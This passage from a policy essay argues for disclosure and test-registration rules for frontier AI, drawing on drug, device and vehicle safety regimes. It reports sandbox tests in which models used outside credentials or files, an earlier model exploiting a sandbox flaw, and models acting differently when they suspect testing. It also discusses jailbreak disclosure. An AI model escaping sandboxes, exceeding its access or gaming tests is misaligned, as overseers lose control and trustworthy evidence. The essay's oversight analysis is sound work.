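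Companies should report each death and serious injury, and they should also publish how many conversations about self-harm their chatbots handle and how often the replies are bad. OpenAI has published both kinds of figures, so this is feasible. Without them, readers would have trouble comparing chatbots, just as they have trouble comparing robotaxi companies without knowing their mileage.

Injury reports are much less useful for tracking misuse, because attackers do not announce what they have done and many failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

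### Coordinated disclosure for misuse

Coordinated disclosure works best for jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. A researcher who finds one can tell the developer, wait for it to adjust its filters and then publish. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a similar proposal, modelled on the work of "white-hat" hackers, who look for security flaws to get them fixed. Bommasani and colleagues add that a jailbreak for one model often works on others, so a warning should reach every developer that might need to act.

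Researchers also need permission to test AI models, because developers' terms of service often forbid the necessary tests. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour that would protect independent evaluators who test in good faith.

The weapon finding fits this disclosure model less well, because the developer cannot simply remove the capability with a patch. Removing the relevant biology from an AI model might make it much less useful to medical researchers. Filters limit who can use the capability, but Mythos 5.1 still has it. If the rule were to publish once a fix existed, a developer could keep the finding secret indefinitely by saying it was still working on one.

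A fixed deadline would solve this problem. For a hosted model, the developer could tell officials within days and publish a summary by release, or within 60 days if the finding comes after release. The FDA's device guidance allows 60 days for distributing a fix, and a hosted model usually needs less time because users don't have to install anything. The summary could state how much the model helps, what training a user would need and what safeguards are in place, but the laboratory steps should stay private. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.1 contains most of this information, so a developer can publish it without revealing those steps.

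For a model with downloadable weights, officials should receive the finding long enough before release to respond. A 60-day delay after release would protect nobody, because people who wanted the model would already have copies.

### Trial rules for test results

The sandbox result resembles a trial result, so a reader needs the same kind of information Nissen needed about Avandia, including the number of scenarios. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios on each model, Mythos 5.2 would have used outside credentials or files in 31 and Opus 5.5 in 33. Chance could easily produce that difference of 0.2 percentage points, since its standard error would be about 0.8 points. The gap between 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 39% for Mythos 5 would be convincing even with 100 scenarios each.

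A reader also needs to know how the test relates to ordinary use. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox, so 3.1% is not an estimate of how often customers will see this behaviour. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A drug trial has a similar weakness if patients can guess whether they are taking the placebo.

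Anthropic also reported evidence from real use, in which an outside testing partner saw the earlier Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. An isolated event like this would suit an incident report, while the percentages from a planned test belong in a register of results.

Drug sponsors must register their trials, so outsiders can notice when results are missing. Without registration, an AI developer could choose which safety tests to publish, as GSK did with its Paxil trials. A developer should therefore register important tests before running them and post the results even if it never releases the model.

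Registration would also help readers judge thresholds. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described an exercise in which expert teams used the model on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. If Anthropic had registered an answer beforehand, readers could check its decision.

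Two features of the drug rules need changing. Their one-year wait is much too long, given that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only 69 days after the date on the card for Mythos 5.1. Publishing the protocol for a weapons test could also be hazardous or help a developer train its model to pass, so the register could publish the test's subject and main measure while officials or auditors kept the full protocol.

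Even with a register, a developer could miscount its test results, so auditors would need the transcripts of those tests, just as the researchers who re-examined Study 329 needed the original case forms.

### Section 6(b) and a shorter accuracy check

Section 6(b) would work even worse for frontier AI than it does for consumer goods. There are so few developers that almost any useful warning would let the public identify the company, which would trigger the notice procedure. A warning that "some AI models" can help with weapons might avoid the procedure, but officials and the public would learn very little from it.

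The procedure is also slow for AI models. A fully contested disclosure could take about 50 days, and the developer might have nearly finished replacing the model by then. The stronger protection for companies' own hazard reports would be a bigger problem. Developers run most of the tests on their own models, so the protection would cover most of the evidence.

Defenders of Section 6(b) have a good point about accuracy, though. The developer usually understands its model and its tests better than an outside evaluator does, and even developers make mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and two days later it corrected a wrong setting in the description of one test and several figures that named the wrong model. Those errors were minor, and a dated list of changes dealt with them adequately, but a wrong figure in an official warning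 about weapons could do more damage.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that companies should have structured opportunities to correct factual errors in an audit, with safeguards against undue influence on its conclusions. SaferProducts.gov is a possible model for time limits on these corrections. A developer could have five business days to point out errors, and the agency would then publish the finding with the developer's comments. A dispute could add at most another five days. In an emergency, the agency could allow 24 hours, as the CPSC did before it named the Rock 'n Play.

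### Proposals that borrow from other industries

Several proposed reporting systems for AI draw on the older ones. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues) calls for developers to report safety-critical information to government and to others in the industry. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) proposes that Congress create a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures and harms. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other sectors to argue for a mixed approach.

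In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues suggest a version of the mixed approach in which developers must report serious incidents and users may do so voluntarily, much as device companies must report to the FDA and patients can. They would start with a narrow list of harms, because important reports can get lost if the list is too broad, and expand it as evidence comes in. Agencies with expertise in each kind of harm would receive the reports, which could stay confidential, although agencies might share anonymised findings with other companies.

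This proposal would give officials much of what the FDA and NHTSA have, but the public might get much less. Douglas Kwazneski searched in vain for reports of stapler failures because they were confidential. Confidentiality would likewise keep a doctor or a parent from learning that others had reported the same problem with a chatbot.

Another, riskier suggestion in the report is that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. The exemption would encourage testing, but tests cannot reveal everything that will happen once millions of people use a model, just as Avandia's early trials could not establish its effect on the heart. A developer that tests well could reasonably get simpler paperwork, but it should still report deaths.

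The report also draws on the history of tobacco companies, which publicly emphasised doubt about the harms of smoking while holding research that confirmed them. Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives, but they conclude that outsiders must be able to verify what a company discloses. That conclusion fits the history of Paxil too.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who advised on the California report, has made the most persistent case for adverse-event reporting. He and his colleagues argued in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on context and may appear only after release, which limits what testing before release can achieve. Two of those colleagues, Lindsey Gailmard and Drew Spence, also worked on the California report, so the two publications are not independent endorsements of the idea.

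Ho made the same argument about a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would bar developers from releasing the largest models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Ho said that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", and urged lawmakers to add adverse-event reporting.

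He is right about harm to users, but for the weapon finding, a system that waits for adverse events would start far too late. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) uses a wider definition of an incident that includes events that could have caused harm. This would cover near misses such as the sandbox breach, but a test result showing a dangerous capability may not be an event, so a complete system needs a separate duty to report such results.

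### Objections to a duty to publish

#### Developers may test less

Requiring companies to publish what they find gives them a reason not to investigate. NHTSA's crash reporting order already has this weakness, because carmakers that collect little data have little to report. SB 53 does not require any particular test, so an AI developer could skip a difficult test of its model's weapons capabilities or choose an easy one.

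One response is to protect companies that report. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and Representative Moran's AI bill would bar the use of a developer's reports against it in lawsuits. These protections make honest reporting less risky, but they may also deny injured people evidence, and confidentiality leaves the public uninformed.

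Disclosure rules would work better if developers also had to run a minimum set of tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Then they could not avoid reporting a danger by choosing not to look for it. Drug companies cannot avoid bad results by running no trials, because they need trials to win approval. AI developers could still run the tests badly, so outside evaluators should check the work or repeat some of it.

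Nobody has yet shown how much a duty to publish would discourage AI testing. Anthropic published the weapon finding while SB 53 was in force, so the duty has not stopped at least one large developer from testing. But Anthropic chose its own tests and thresholds, and a less willing company could comply while testing far less.

#### Unverified findings may mislead

Critics of early publication can cite Avandia and the antidepressant warnings. An AI finding could be wrong in similar ways, especially if a model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

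But secrecy misleads people too, as it did the surgeons who relied on staplers. The FDA's list of drug signals is a workable compromise. A similar list for AI could include suspected capabilities, with entries removed when further tests ruled out the risk.

Restricting a product should also require stronger evidence than publishing a finding about it. The evidence on Avandia was good enough to publish but not to restrict the drug. A single worrying test could justify a dated public entry and more testing, but an order to withdraw a model should require stronger evidence.

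Findings also go out of date, and an old reassuring finding can mislead as badly as a false alarm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. A register of capability findings could follow the same practice, so that readers don't assume a result for one version of a model applies to the next.

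#### Regulators lack staff

This objection is strong for reports of harm to users. NHTSA and the FDA have struggled to read the reports they already receive, and chatbots have far more users than products like surgical staplers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the federal cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be much larger.

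There would be far fewer dangerous-capability findings than consumer product reports. If ten developers each released six models a year and ran 20 important tests on each, officials would receive 1,200 results a year, or about five per working day. A small office could read them all if it had people who understood biology, cybersecurity and machine learning. Hiring those people would be difficult, because AI companies want them too.

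Private auditors could supply some of the expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine confidential evidence, give full reports to company boards and in some cases to regulators, and publish redacted versions. Because developers would often pay their own auditors, Brundage and colleagues also recommend disclosing financial ties and preventing companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They acknowledge that there are currently too few auditors.

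A shortage of government staff is a reason to publish more of the reports on user harm, with private details removed, because outsiders who search them can make up for some of the shortage. Neither the state trooper in the Cobalt case nor the cardiologist who pooled the Avandia trials worked for the regulator. Much of the detail in misuse findings must stay secret, so the government has to employ enough experts of its own to read them.
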